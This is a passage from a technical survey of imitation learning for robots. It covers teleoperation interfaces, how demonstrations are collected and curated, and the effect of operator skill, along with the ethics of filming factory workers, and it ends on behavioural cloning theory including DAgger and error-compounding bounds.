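for a fixed number of robot fingers. Suppose the thumb carried 6 units and two other fingers carried 3 each. With four robot fingers, the best choice is two for the thumb and one for each of the others, so that no robot finger carries more than 3. Yoo and colleagues report higher success rates than with methods that copied the hand's posture. The method needs the forces, however, and ordinary video or motion capture doesn't supply them.

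Liu, Pathak and Kitani (2022), in *HERD*, changed the robot's body gradually instead. They first trained a policy for a simulated five-fingered hand from human demonstrations. They then shrank the extra fingers and adjusted the joints in small steps until the hand became a commercial two-finger or three-finger gripper, retraining the policy as the hand changed. The human demonstrations provide a starting point, but the final movements come from reinforcement learning, which again needs a reward and a simulator.

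### Simpler controls, corrections and stand-ins

Another option is to have the person demonstrate only the main points of a task. In *Interactive Disambiguation for Behavior Tree Execution* (Iovino, Doğan and colleagues, 2022), the user moves a robot arm to an object by hand and selects "pick", then moves it to the destination and selects "place" or "drop". The system keeps only the end points, and a motion planner computes the path between them. The system needs at least three demonstrations, with the objects in different positions, to work out whether a target is relative to, say, the banana or the bowl. Losing the path, speed and rhythm of the person's movement does little harm when the task is moving a banana, but a backflip depends on all three.

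Guiding the body by hand preserves the path of the movement. This worked well for the robot hand in *KineDex*, but Iovino and colleagues note that people can move only a limited number of joints and a limited amount of mass. One person can't set all 17 of the Humanoid's joints at once while it balances. Praveena and colleagues add that the recording can include irrelevant stops where the demonstrator changed grip.

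Corrections require less work than full demonstrations, but the agent must already do something worth correcting. Each correction can also be as hard to enter as a demonstration. A viewer may see that the Humanoid is leaning too far forward without knowing which of its 17 torques to change. Pushing a real robot into a better position is easier, but Metz and colleagues point out that software must then translate the push into the agent's actions.

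Many experiments use recordings of a trained agent instead of human demonstrations, as Metz and colleagues did when they compared six types of feedback. To train such an agent, researchers usually need a reward for the task, which is what real demonstrations are supposed to replace. The agent can also set every joint at every step, without a human's reaction delay, so its recordings are little evidence of whether a person could produce similar ones.

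Artificial demonstrations may also be a poor guide to which learning method to use. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents with different versions of one family of imitation methods, using both human and artificial demonstrations. They concluded that artificial demonstrations are not a good proxy for human ones, and that methods tested only on artificial demonstrations may do badly with human ones.

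### Robot hands and humanoids since 2025

People are skilled with their own hands but often fail when they control a robot hand with several fingers. *DexterityGen* (2025) gives several reasons. The operator can't fully perceive the contact between the robot's fingers and the object, the robot's fingertips are often rougher and stiffer than human ones, and most systems provide no intuitive way to control force. *TypeTele* (2025) adds that some useful robot grasps are physically impossible for a human hand, so an operator can't produce them by having the robot copy their own hand.

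Success rates rose sharply when researchers added a trained controller between the operator and the robot. In *Towards Human-level Dexterous Teleoperation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested seven tasks that involve turning an object within one hand, such as using a hammer or replacing a light bulb. When the robot's fingers directly copied the operator's, 6 of 105 attempts succeeded. In the new system, cameras track the operator's fingertips and an object in the operator's hand. The controller, which was trained in simulation, receives these positions as goals and chooses finger movements that should reach them. With this system, 79 of 105 attempts succeeded.

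The researchers then used the system to record 50 demonstrations for each of three shorter tasks and trained one policy per task by behavioural cloning. The policies succeeded in 7 of 15 trials at installing a bulb, 11 of 15 at hammering and 6 of 15 at sweeping with a brush. Extending the interface still takes a lot of work, because each new object requires its own recordings of human handling and its own trained controller. The system also depends on motion-capture equipment.

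In *DexFLEX*, Wan, Lai and colleagues (2026) found a similar improvement with a sensor glove. Their controller generates several short finger movements, predicts how each would change the robot's contact with the object, and picks one that follows the operator without losing the grip. Across six tool-use tasks, the success rate rose from 29.2% with the glove alone to 78.3% with the controller. On the hardest task, it rose from 10% to 65%.

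Both teams also tested the controller from *DexterityGen*. It averaged 52.5% in the experiments by Wan and colleagues but 0% in those by Li, Chen and colleagues, who used different tasks and a different main robot hand. So a controller that makes one set of demonstrations possible may not help with another.

Humanoid robots have even more joints to coordinate, yet people have now recorded many hours of demonstrations on them. *LocoManiLab* (2026) contains 51.5 hours of remote-controlled demonstrations in simulation and about 9 hours on a real robot. Operators used a VR headset and hand controllers. *Teleopit* (2026) trained two policies on 96 successful demonstrations, in which operators controlled a real humanoid's body, hands and viewpoint through VR.

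These operators don't set the robot's joint torques themselves. In *HUMANO* (2026), software compresses the operator's movement into a short code, and a trained whole-body controller turns the code into commands for the joints. The policy learns to predict the same code, so it needs the same controller when it runs. *HumanoidUMI* (2026) notes that controlling a humanoid remotely typically requires a physical robot, skilled operators and careful safety supervision, and proposes recording people with VR trackers and handheld grippers instead.

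The results for hands and humanoids suggest that whether a person can demonstrate a task often depends on the interface as well as the task. A person who can't supply 17 torques may easily supply a pose. But a controller that simplifies the interface can also take over the skill that the demonstration was meant to teach. If a trained controller produced the Half Cheetah's gait, a person could control its speed with a joystick, but the recording would teach an agent only when to speed up or slow down.

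### A pilot test before collecting data

A short trial can show whether demonstrations are practical for a given task and interface. The main measurements are the success rate and the time per successful demonstration, which should include time spent on failed attempts and resets. Leaving out the failures can make the worse interface look better. In Wan and colleagues' experiments, successful attempts took 27.5 seconds on average with the glove alone and 32.0 seconds with the controller's help. If failed attempts took just as long, each success required about 94 seconds of attempts with the glove alone and 41 seconds with help.

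Wan and colleagues gave their two operators 30 minutes to get used to each interface and then ran 20 trials per task. That is a reasonable size for a pilot, but 20 failures in a row don't prove that a task is impossible, because the true success rate could be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). At that rate, with one-minute attempts, collecting 50 successful demonstrations would take about six hours, which may be acceptable for a valuable task.

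The trial should also show whether people improve with practice. Praveena and colleagues note that earlier studies took falling times over repeated trials as a sign that an input method is easy to learn. A team could compare each operator's first ten attempts with their last ten. If the success rate rises or the time falls, more practice may be the simplest fix. If neither changes, the team can try another interface with the same people. If experienced operators fail with every available interface, comparisons are the next option to try, provided that people can judge the task. The team can check this by showing them pairs of clips, one of a successful attempt and one of a failed attempt, and counting how often they pick the successful one.

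## Collecting demonstrations and checking their quality

After a successful pilot, a team has to decide what to record, who should record it and which recordings to keep. A successful demonstration can still train a poor policy, so checking that the demonstrator completed the task isn't enough.

### A collection procedure

The team should define success before anyone starts recording. The instruction "Put the mug in the box" doesn't specify whether an attempt counts if the mug is dropped or arrives after two minutes. In *Training Humans to Teach Robots*, Sun, Zhu and Howard (2026) counted a robot's attempt as successful only if it finished without help, without losing the object and without a collision or other unsafe contact. Some results need a separate check. Gao and colleagues point out that a robot can make all the right washing movements and still not get the cup clean.

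Written instructions should settle choices that the task leaves open, such as where to grip the mug and how fast to move. Operators then need practice and comments on their attempts. *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* (2026) notes that novices typically move more slowly than experts, make more errors and produce less stable demonstrations. Its system gives operators feedback in plain language after each recording.

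Demonstrations should cover the range of starting conditions the agent will meet later. For *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) recorded 225 demonstrations of a robot arm dropping a green ball into a basket, in nine batches with slightly different lighting. Cowling kept 25 of them, spread across all nine batches, out of training. The held-out data should consist of whole demonstrations, because neighbouring frames of a recording are almost identical and a random split of frames would put near-copies of the test data into the training data.

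Failed attempts are worth keeping as contrasting examples for a reward model, but they should stay out of the data for behavioural cloning. *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021) introduced the robomimic datasets. For one of them, an operator moved a can into a bin from 100 starting positions, then threw it outside the bin from the same positions. A policy trained on all 200 recordings succeeded in 70% of simulated trials, while the same type of policy trained on 200 successful recordings succeeded in every trial.

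Recoveries need more care because they contain both a mistake and its correction. If the gripper misses the can and the operator corrects the error, the team can mark where the correction starts and train only on what follows.

### Why demonstrations are rarely optimal

Real recordings often fall short of the optimal behaviour that the formal definition assumes, sometimes in ways that look harmless.

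In Cowling's recordings, the arm sat idle for a moment before the operator moved it. Diffusion Policy, one type of policy trained on these recordings, failed to leave its starting position in 96% of trials. The idle frames probably taught it to stay still, and staying still produced the same camera image again. When Cowling cut the idle frames from the training data, success in matched comparisons rose from 2 of 40 trials to 34 of 70. Two other policy types always started moving, so the harm from idle frames depends on the learning method.

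Demonstrators also make mistakes, such as missed grasps, and they differ in style. A style that works for a human operator may fail when a trained policy uses it. *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (Chen, Lessing and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of picking up a spoon by the edge of its bowl, which an operator can manage, although the spoon tends to slip when a trained policy tries it.

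Sometimes the demonstrator knows something the agent does not. Gao and colleagues note that a camera image can leave an object's weight and friction uncertain. People also act on what happened earlier in the task. A policy that remembers earlier observations can recover some of this missing information. In a simulated task called Square, where a robot places a square nut on a rod, Mandlekar and colleagues found that memory raised the success rate from 78.7% to 84.0% with one operator's data and from 52.7% to 78.0% with data from six operators. Memory can't supply information that the robot never sensed, such as the weight a person felt in their hand.

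Even a flawless recording may show behaviour that the person doesn't want from a machine. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) found that people preferred a car that drove significantly more defensively than they did. They tended to choose the style they believed was their own, but they actually drove more aggressively, so a car that copied them faithfully would have been too aggressive for them. People who trust AI and self-driving cars may be an exception. Florida Atlantic University's *Do Passengers Want Self-Driving Cars to Behave More or Less Like Them?* reports that they wanted a car that matched their own driving. A team can check for this mismatch by showing demonstrators their recordings and asking whether they would want the agent to behave that way.

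### Successful demonstrations that teach badly

Sun and colleagues tested how much inconsistency among demonstrations can lower a policy's success rate, even when every demonstration succeeds. They used scripts to generate sets of 30 simulated demonstrations. When the path, the gripper's angle and the timing were all consistent, the policies succeeded in 87.5% of trials at grasping and 62.5% at inserting a peg. When any one of the three varied, success fell to 12.5% or less.

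They then tried to teach people this consistency. Twenty novices practised lifting a prism, and half of them wore a headset that showed a corridor for the path, the acceptable grip angles and a speed limit. Everyone then recorded 30 demonstrations without these cues. Policies trained on the guided group's recordings succeeded in 75% of trials, up from 14% before practice. The other group had practised just as much, but its policies went from 17% to 15%. Two months later, without a refresher, the guided group's policies averaged 84.6% at grasping five kinds of fruit, compared with 45.6% for the other group.

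This is strong evidence that practice alone may not be enough, and that operators need to know what to keep constant. But experts had designed the cues for this robot, and the researchers used only one type of policy. Demonstrations might not need to be as consistent with a larger dataset or a policy that handles variation better.

Software that helps the operator can also make the recordings better training data. In *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (2026), people controlled a robot to mesh gears, with and without a software assistant. The policy trained on successful assisted demonstrations inserted the gear in 9 of 20 trials, while the policy trained on the same number of successful unassisted demonstrations never did.

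### Operator skill and mixed teams

For robomimic, Mandlekar and colleagues had six people each record 50 demonstrations of a task. Two were experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced. A seventh dataset came from a single experienced operator. The success rates on Square were:

| Operators | Demonstrations | Cloning without memory | Cloning with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two inexperienced | 100 | 22.0% | 39.3% |
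| Two adequate | 100 | 27.3% | 45.3% |
| Two experienced | 100 | 58.7% | 66.0% |
| Two experienced, two inexperienced | 200 | 46.7% | 73.3% |
| All six | 300 | 52.7% | 78.0% |
| One experienced | 200 | 78.7% | 84.0% |

Adding 100 demonstrations from inexperienced operators to data from two experienced operators made the policy without memory worse and the one with memory better. Both policies performed best when trained on one experienced operator's data, even though the six-person dataset was larger.

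In *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026) used the same recordings to estimate how many times more demonstrations a team needs from the inexperienced pair than from the experienced pair to reach the same success rate. On Square, the ratio is 1.55 with robomimic's limit of 25 seconds per attempt, but 1.11 with a limit of 100 seconds. The policies had mostly copied the inexperienced operators' slowness, and many finished the task after the 25-second limit. On the can task, the longer limit reduces the ratio only from 1.88 to 1.61, so slowness explains much less of the gap there.

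Mixing the groups has a further cost. If each demonstration kept its value in a mixed dataset, the number needed, relative to experienced operators alone, would be k in

$$\frac{1}{k} = (1-p) + \frac{p}{1.55}$$

where p is the share from inexperienced operators. For an even mix, k is 1.22. Guo and colleagues found that the policies needed 13% more than this, or about 1.4 times as many. Given 100 seconds and 100 demonstrations, the even mix even did worse than inexperienced operators alone, at 47% against 52%. Combining the two experienced operators also lowered success in a test with 40 demonstrations, which suggests that differences in style are part of the problem.

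The inexperienced operators also took 1.93 times as long per demonstration on Square, so matching the experienced pair took about three times the recording time (1.55 × 1.93). Hiring the slower operators therefore saves money only if their hourly pay is less than a third as high. These ratios come from two people per group in a simulator, so a team would have to measure its own.

### Different situations and repeated ones

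Repeating a demonstration in the same situation helps a policy learn those movements but teaches it little about other situations. The Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes an operator who can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee. A robot trained on two hundred such recordings may learn to pour into that cup but still be unprepared for a taller one.

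Cowling cites a study by Lin and colleagues in which performance in new settings depended far more on the number of different environments and objects than on the number of demonstrations. Data companies vary the objects for this reason. NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) describes workers at the Indian company Objectways opening and closing dozens of bottles of different sizes and materials. An employee said that a robot trained on steel plates, which are common in India, could crush the ceramic plates used in many American homes.

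Demonstrations can differ in method as well as in situation. In a follow-up test, Sun and colleagues had people record 30 demonstrations on each side of an obstacle. The policies kept using both routes, and those trained on the guided group's demonstrations succeeded about twice as often as the others (48.5% against 24.5%). Including both routes did not reduce the guided group's advantage.

Selecting demonstrations for unusual movements can make the trained policy worse. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CuraEval*, used a measure of path diversity to keep 75 of robomimic's 300 Square demonstrations. The resulting policy succeeded in 41.7% of trials, compared with 62.5% for a policy trained on 75 demonstrations chosen at random. Of the 75 chosen for diversity, 51 came from the least skilled operators and only two from the most skilled.

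### Scoring and removing demonstrations

Teams often use software to find weak recordings, because watching thousands of them takes too long. This is called *curation*. The method of Chen and colleagues uses the robot's own failures:

1. Train a policy on all the demonstrations.
2. Run saved versions of the policy from different points in training, and label each rollout a success or a failure.
3. Train small classifiers to predict, from the robot's position at each step, whether the rollout will succeed. Keep the classifier that does best on rollouts from the last version of the policy.
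4. Apply it to every step of each demonstration and average the results. Discard demonstrations whose average is below a threshold, and train a new policy on the rest.

The threshold is the classifier's average prediction on its own training rollouts. If that average is 0.6, the method keeps a demonstration that averages 0.7 and discards one that averages 0.5. This filtering raised average success from 79.9% to 94.4% in a simulated peg task, and by 15 to 40 percentage points in four real tasks. In one of the real tasks, the method tended to remove demonstrations in which the robot gripped a pen by the edge of its cap. The method needs an initial policy that sometimes succeeds, and discarding demonstrations can leave no examples of some situations.

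Lee, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Quality over Quantity*, instead estimate how much each recording helps the policy predict a few good demonstrations. They first train a policy on everything. For each recorded step, they compute the gradient, which is the direction in which training on that step would change the network, and scale it to length 1. They then compare it with the gradients from the good demonstrations and keep the closest match:

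$$\text{score}(s,a) = \max_{(s',a')} g(s',a')^{\top} g(s,a)$$

Here g is the scaled gradient, and (s′, a′) runs over the steps of the good demonstrations. A score near 1 means that training on the recorded step also improves the prediction of a good step. The researchers average the scores over each recording, keep the highest-scoring recordings and retrain the policy on them. On a real banana-grasping task, the retrained policy succeeded in 86.7% of trials, compared with 56.7% for the best rival selection method. In simulation, the success rates were 99.2% and 76.0%.

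These gains may not carry over to ordinary datasets. In both experiments, at least 40% of the recordings were failures, and the researchers gave the method the number of successful ones to keep. A team that labels success during collection could remove the failures without scoring. Lee and colleagues also had a good result with recordings that included no failures, when they selected recordings of four other objects to teach the robot to pick up a banana. Most of the datasets Chen and colleagues used were designed to mix different strategies.

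Xu and colleagues ran a harder test, using only successful demonstrations with natural differences between operators. No selection method significantly outperformed training on all the data. On Square, training on the shortest half of the demonstrations gave 76.5%, which beat a random half (70.7%) but not the full set (79.7%). One apparent gain of ten points became a loss of one point when they changed how they evaluated the same training runs. Selection may still give small gains, but a team should compare any selected subset with both a random subset of the same size and the full dataset.

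It also helps to know what a score measures. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) proposes ranking demonstrations by the spectral power of their movements, as a sign of inefficient control. Xu and colleagues showed that the version they tested reduces to

$$W = T\sum_{t}\lVert x_t\rVert^2$$

where T is the number of steps and x_t the gripper's position. Playing the positions in a different order gives the same score, so it cannot tell smooth movement from jerky movement. On Square, it ranked the demonstrations almost exactly by length. *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (2026) adds that scores based only on actions miss structural defects that harm policies.

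### Why low prediction error does not establish success

Lee and colleagues judge recordings by how well they help a policy predict held-out demonstrations. Cowling tested whether policies that predict more accurately also succeed more often, using four types of policy and 930 trials on a real arm. Prediction error was the average difference between the policy's actions and the demonstrator's on the 25 held-out recordings. The policies with the lowest error had been trained on the recordings with idle frames. They succeeded in only 3 of 110 trials, and usually they didn't move at all.

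Part of this comparison is unfair because the error was measured over 24 future steps for some policies and 100 for others. But SmolVLA and π0.5 were both scored over 50 steps. With 200 training demonstrations, their errors were almost equal (4.98 for SmolVLA and 5.11 for π0.5), yet SmolVLA succeeded 38% of the time and π0.5 73%. Once the arm had started moving, they succeeded about equally often, so the gap came mostly from SmolVLA failing to start more often. The held-out data could not show this failure because the demonstrator always moved.

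A held-out test also misses compounding error, because it tests the policy only in situations the demonstrator encountered. Averaging the error gives a one-centimetre miss in empty space the same weight as one during a grasp. Mandlekar and colleagues found that choosing the saved policy with the lowest held-out loss could cut success by 10% to 100% relative to the best saved policy. Held-out error can help check that a policy has learned something, but the team still has to run the policy on the task.

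### The cost of recordings and the people who make them

Remote control is expensive because each operator needs a robot. Potter (2026) adds in *How to Train Your Robot* that only a fraction of the resulting data seems useful for training. Companies are therefore also paying for recordings of people working without robots. According to NPR, developers need millions of hours of such footage.

The work has spread quickly. DW's *India's workers train AI that may replace them* (2026) reports that thousands of Indian factory workers wear cameras and that AI companies buy the footage. Dawn reports that one Objectways subcontractor has 2,000 contributors, some of whom wear motion sensors on their wrists, hands and legs. *Sensors, head-mounted cameras, recordings* (Zhou, 2026) describes a similar mobilisation in China. In the United States, the startup Memories.ai uses gig workers and says its customers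 include three frontier AI labs, according to *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026).

Some people are paid by the hour to record themselves, but many factory workers have had little say in being recorded. NPR interviewed Shoba Kirubakaran, who packs aprons in the southern Indian city of Karur and had been told three times to wear a camera. She learned its purpose from the reporter. She earns $90 a month, or roughly 40 cents an hour, for working six days a week from about 9 a.m. to 6 p.m. GoodElectronics' *Indian factory workers raise concerns over AI data collection and automation* summarises a Guardian investigation which found that factories were paid to take part, while many workers were not fully informed about how companies would use or sell the recordings.

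At a garment factory near Delhi, workers who doubted the official explanation for the cameras opened them and played the memory cards on their phones. They found recordings of their hands and conversations, according to The Wire's *Told to train AI models, Indian workers fought back*. By contrast, the novices in the study by Sun and colleagues gave informed consent under a university's ethics approval. Comparable consent in a factory would mean telling workers what the camera captures and who may buy the footage, and letting them refuse without risking their jobs.

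Workers told DW they worried about surveillance, job losses and weak legal protection. The head of Objectways told NPR that robots would probably cost more than human labour in India, so robots may not replace workers there soon. But the footage can be used to train robots for use elsewhere. Kirubakaran told NPR that packing is the only job she knows.

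## Training a policy to copy the demonstrations

Supervised learning on the checked recordings is the easy part of behavioural cloning. A policy's mistakes affect its later inputs, since steering badly changes what its camera will show a moment later, whereas a photo classifier that mislabels one picture still receives the next as usual. Much of the research on cloning deals with the consequences of this feedback.

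### The training procedure

Santana gives pseudocode for the training, which comes down to the first four of these steps. The fifth is the test.

1. Split the trajectories into state-action pairs.
2. Choose how the network expresses an action. For a short list of actions, it gives each one a probability. For a continuous action such as a steering angle, it gives the centre of a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution).
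3. Choose a loss that is small when the network considers the demonstrator's action likely.
4. Shuffle the pairs, divide them into small batches, and after each batch adjust the network's weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Go through the whole dataset many times.
5. Run the policy on the task and count the successes.

With a list of actions, the network first produces a preference score y for each action, and the *softmax* function converts the scores into probabilities:

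$$\pi(a_i \mid s) = \frac{e^{y_i}}{\sum_j e^{y_j}}$$

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for left, straight and right become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The loss is the negative log-likelihood, −ln π(a | s), where a is the action the person took. If the driver turned left, the loss is −ln 0.67, about 0.41. If the driver turned right, the loss is about 2.41, and training changes the network more. The same loss is used to train language models on written demonstrations, with words in place of steering commands.

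For a continuous action, the negative log-likelihood under a bell curve with centre μ(s) and spread σ is

$$-\ln \pi(a \mid s) = \frac{(a-\mu(s))^2}{2\sigma^2} + \ln\sigma + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2\pi$$

If the designer fixes σ, only the first term depends on the network, so minimising this loss is the same as minimising the squared error between the predicted and demonstrated actions. A designer who uses squared error therefore implicitly assumes that the demonstrators' actions in any one state scatter around a single best value.

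### Averaging a left turn and a right turn

That assumption can cause a crash. Suppose a box lies in the road, and half the drivers steer 20 degrees to the left (−20) while the other half steer 20 degrees to the right (+20). If the network predicts an angle m, its average squared error is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(m+20)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(m-20)^2 = m^2 + 400$$

The error is lowest at m = 0, which takes the car straight into the box. Either angle the drivers chose gives an error of 800, twice as much. More drives with the same split don't help, because the average stays at 0. If 70% of the drivers go left, the prediction moves only to −8 degrees, and the car may still hit the box.

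*Primary-Fine Decoupling for Action Generation in Robotic Imitation* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem for a robot gripper with an obstacle in front of it. Researchers call such data *multimodal*, because the distribution of actions has more than one peak, or mode. One solution is to divide the steering range into bins and treat each bin as a separate action. The softmax can then give a probability of 0.5 to each of the bins around −20 and +20 degrees, and almost nothing to the bins between them. But if each bin is 5 degrees wide, the steering can be up to 2.5 degrees off the intended angle, and it moves in jumps.

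Generative action models keep the action continuous. They take a random input z along with the observation, so the same view of the box can lead to a left turn for one value of z and a right turn for another. Training does not reward the average of two good actions. In a *diffusion policy*, a widely used type, the random input is a noisy action, and the network removes the noise in several steps until the action resembles one a demonstrator would have taken.

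If the policy draws a fresh z at every step, it may start to the left, switch to the right and still hit the box. To avoid this, Lei and colleagues use two networks. One always picks the most probable coarse mode for the next few actions, and the other fills in the details. On 18 simulated manipulation tasks, this method succeeded 72% of the time on average, compared with 51% for the best earlier methods in their comparison and 30% for the original diffusion policy.

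Generative models may also help for reasons unrelated to multiple modes. In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) compared generative policies with ordinary regression on 28 benchmarks. They attribute most of the generative policies' advantage to a combination of adding noise during training and computing the action in several steps, each with its own training signal. Better results from a generative policy therefore don't show that the demonstrators used several strategies. A team can check that directly by plotting the demonstrators' paths from similar starting points.

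### How small mistakes add up

Even a policy that has learned a sensible action for every recorded state will sometimes choose a wrong action. If the error rate is 1% per step and a run lasts 100 steps, the chance of a run with no errors is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

The cost of the errors depends on whether the policy can recover. If it never recovers, step t goes wrong unless all of the first t steps were right, so the expected number of wrong steps is

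$$\sum_{t=1}^{100}\left(1 - 0.99^t\right) \approx 37$$

If the policy corrects every error at once, the expected number is 100 × 0.01 = 1. (The two 37s agree only because the error rate times the number of steps happens to be 1.) Other error rates and lengths give:

| Error rate | Steps | Runs with no error | Wrong steps without recovery | Wrong steps with immediate recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
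| 1% | 100 | 37% | 37 | 1 |
| 1% | 200 | 13% | 114 | 2 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 90% | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 200 | 82% | 18.8 | 0.2 |

At the lower error rate, doubling the length of the task nearly quadruples the damage when there is no recovery. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a general limit with this quadratic growth. Let J be the expected total cost of a run, with each step costing between 0 and 1. If the cloned policy π̂ errs with probability ε in the states that the demonstrator π* visits, then over T steps

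$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

The bound has one factor of T because the policy can make a mistake at any step, and another because a mistake can spoil every step that follows. For 100 steps at a 0.1% error rate, the bound allows 10 extra units of cost, about twice the 4.9 in the table. At 1% it allows 100, the cost of getting every step wrong, so it is no longer useful. The bound is still tight in the sense that cost grows quadratically on some tasks.

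The error rate in the bound applies only to states the demonstrator visited. The recordings may contain nothing like a car halfway onto the verge, so the policy's error rate in that state could be 1% or 100%.

### Labelling the states the agent reaches

The obvious remedy is to find out where the policy goes and ask the demonstrator what to do there. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, turned this into an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

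1. Train a first policy on ordinary demonstrations.
2. Run the policy and record the states it reaches.
3. Have the demonstrator label each of those states with the action they would have taken.
4. Add the new pairs to all the earlier ones and train a new policy on everything.
5. Repeat from step 2, and keep the policy that does best in validation.

In early rounds, the demonstrator can control a randomly chosen share of the steps, which keeps a poor first policy from visiting only states that a better policy would never reach.

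Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a track that floats in space. A person supplied the steering, and each round added one lap, or about 1,000 steps. Ordinary cloning did not improve with more laps, because the person's laps were all much alike and included no examples of recovering. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off the track after 5 rounds, and never did after 15.

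In Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The player trained to copy it often got stuck against obstacles, because no demonstration showed how to escape from that position. DAgger added those positions to the data, and the player learned to get free.

The guarantee for DAgger replaces one factor of T with a measure of how costly a single mistake is:

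$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon + \text{constant}$$

Here ε is the loss of the best available policy on the states collected over all the rounds, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over right afterwards. If the demonstrator can recover at once, u is about 1 and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. If even the demonstrator can't recover, such as when the robot has dropped a glass, u can be as large as T, which makes the growth quadratic again.

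The algorithm requires a lot of work from the person. Twenty rounds of the kart game required about 20,000 steering labels, all for driving the person did not control. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) point out in *HG-DAgger* that labeling without full control of the car feels something like steering with a delay, which is likely to make the labels worse. Letting a half-trained policy drive can also be dangerous.

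In the human-gated version of DAgger, a person watches the policy drive and takes over when it gets into trouble. The software records the person's actions as new training data until they hand control back. The method also learns a threshold for the policy's uncertainty, which helps predict where the trained policy will be unsafe. In simulated and real driving, the method outperformed DAgger and ordinary cloning. The person still has to supervise every run, and may step in too late to show how to avoid the trouble.

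### Task length and the number of demonstrations

For more than a decade, the quadratic bound was the standard argument for DAgger over plain cloning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that it makes cloning look worse than it has to be. Let n be the number of demonstrations, H the number of steps in the task, R the largest possible total reward and |Π| the number of policies the network could represent. Up to a constant factor, the older analysis limits the reward that cloning loses relative to the demonstrator to

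$$\frac{R\,H\ln|\Pi|}{n}, \qquad\text{and the new one to}\qquad \frac{R\ln|\Pi|}{n}$$

Suppose the network can represent a million policies, a run earns 1 for success and 0 for failure, and there are 200 demonstrations. If the constant factor is 1, the new limit is 0.07, so the policy's success rate is at most 7 percentage points below the demonstrator's, whether the task takes 100 steps or 1,000. The old limit for 100 steps is 6.9, which is no constraint because two success rates can't differ by more than 1. Real networks can represent far more than a million policies, so teams can use the formula as a guide to how the number of demonstrations needed grows, but not to calculate how many to record.

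The new analysis is based on whole trajectories. Summing the negative log-likelihoods of the steps in a drive gives the negative log-likelihood of the whole action sequence, so a policy that assigns a probability near zero to even one of the driver's actions incurs a large loss for that drive.

The reasoning is simplest when neither the demonstrator nor the policy acts at random. Suppose a policy would depart from the demonstrator somewhere in 10% of drives. The chance that it matches the demonstrator throughout 100 recorded drives is 0.9¹⁰⁰, about 0.003%. A policy that fits all the recordings therefore almost certainly departs in only a few drives, and each of those departures lowers the drive's total reward by at most R. This calculation doesn't depend on the length of the drive. The term ln|Π| accounts for the chance that one of many bad policies may fit all the recordings by luck.

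This result is compatible with the quadratic bound, which takes the error rate per step as given. A policy with a 1% error rate spread evenly over 100 steps makes at least one error in 63% of drives, so ten recorded drives would almost certainly reveal its errors. The policies that training can't rule out may have the same average error rate, but they concentrate their errors in a few drives.

Foster and colleagues attach several conditions:

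- The network must be able to represent the demonstrator's policy.
- It must use the same weights at every step. If each step has its own separate policy, the factor H returns.
- The total reward must have a fixed limit. If every step can earn 1, then R equals H and the requirement grows in proportion to the length of the task.
- The simple formula also assumes a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same state. With a demonstrator who acts partly at random and a reward at every step, quadratic growth can be unavoidable unless mistakes are recoverable.

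Under these conditions, they proved that querying the demonstrator during training, as DAgger does, can't improve on cloning in general without further assumptions about the policies. They still expect such queries to help in practice, but consider existing theory too coarse to explain when. In their experiments with a simulated walking body and the Atari game BeamRider, cloning did not get worse as tasks got longer. The demonstrators in these experiments were trained programs, whose choices a network can represent easily. A person who silently counts to three before letting go of an object breaks the first condition if the network sees only the current image.

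### Exponential growth with continuous actions

The result also depends on the policy matching the demonstrator exactly in most runs. This is realistic when the actions are words or a choice between "left" and "right", but not when the action is a steering angle, where 4.99 degrees instead of 5 counts as a departure. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that no learner can reach the required kind of accuracy when a deterministic demonstrator chooses from a continuous range. A small error always remains, and the outcome depends on how the system responds to it.

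If a deviation grows by 10% per step, an error of 0.1 millimetres becomes 1.4 metres after 100 steps. If it shrinks by 10% per step, it soon vanishes, and engineers call the system *stable*. Cloning can be unsafe even in a stable system, because the policy's reactions can make the system unstable, much as a nervous driver can cause a car to weave when it would have run straight without steering.

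Simchowitz and colleagues proved that the learner's errors can grow exponentially even when the system is stable and the demonstrator's behaviour is smooth and deterministic. Their proof uses two systems, each with a demonstrator who keeps it stable but would destabilise the other. The learner can't tell from the recordings which system it is facing. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would not copy the demonstrator. If the learner does anything else, its errors grow exponentially in one of the two.

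The theorem covers policies that respond smoothly to the current state, with at most a fixed amount of random noise. It applies however they were trained, so replacing squared error with another loss doesn't help. Policies can avoid this particular construction if they respond abruptly, use randomness that varies with the state, or commit to several actions at a time. This may partly explain why diffusion policies work well even when the demonstrator has only one strategy. If the system may itself be unstable, then in some cases no method that learns only from the demonstrations can avoid the problem.

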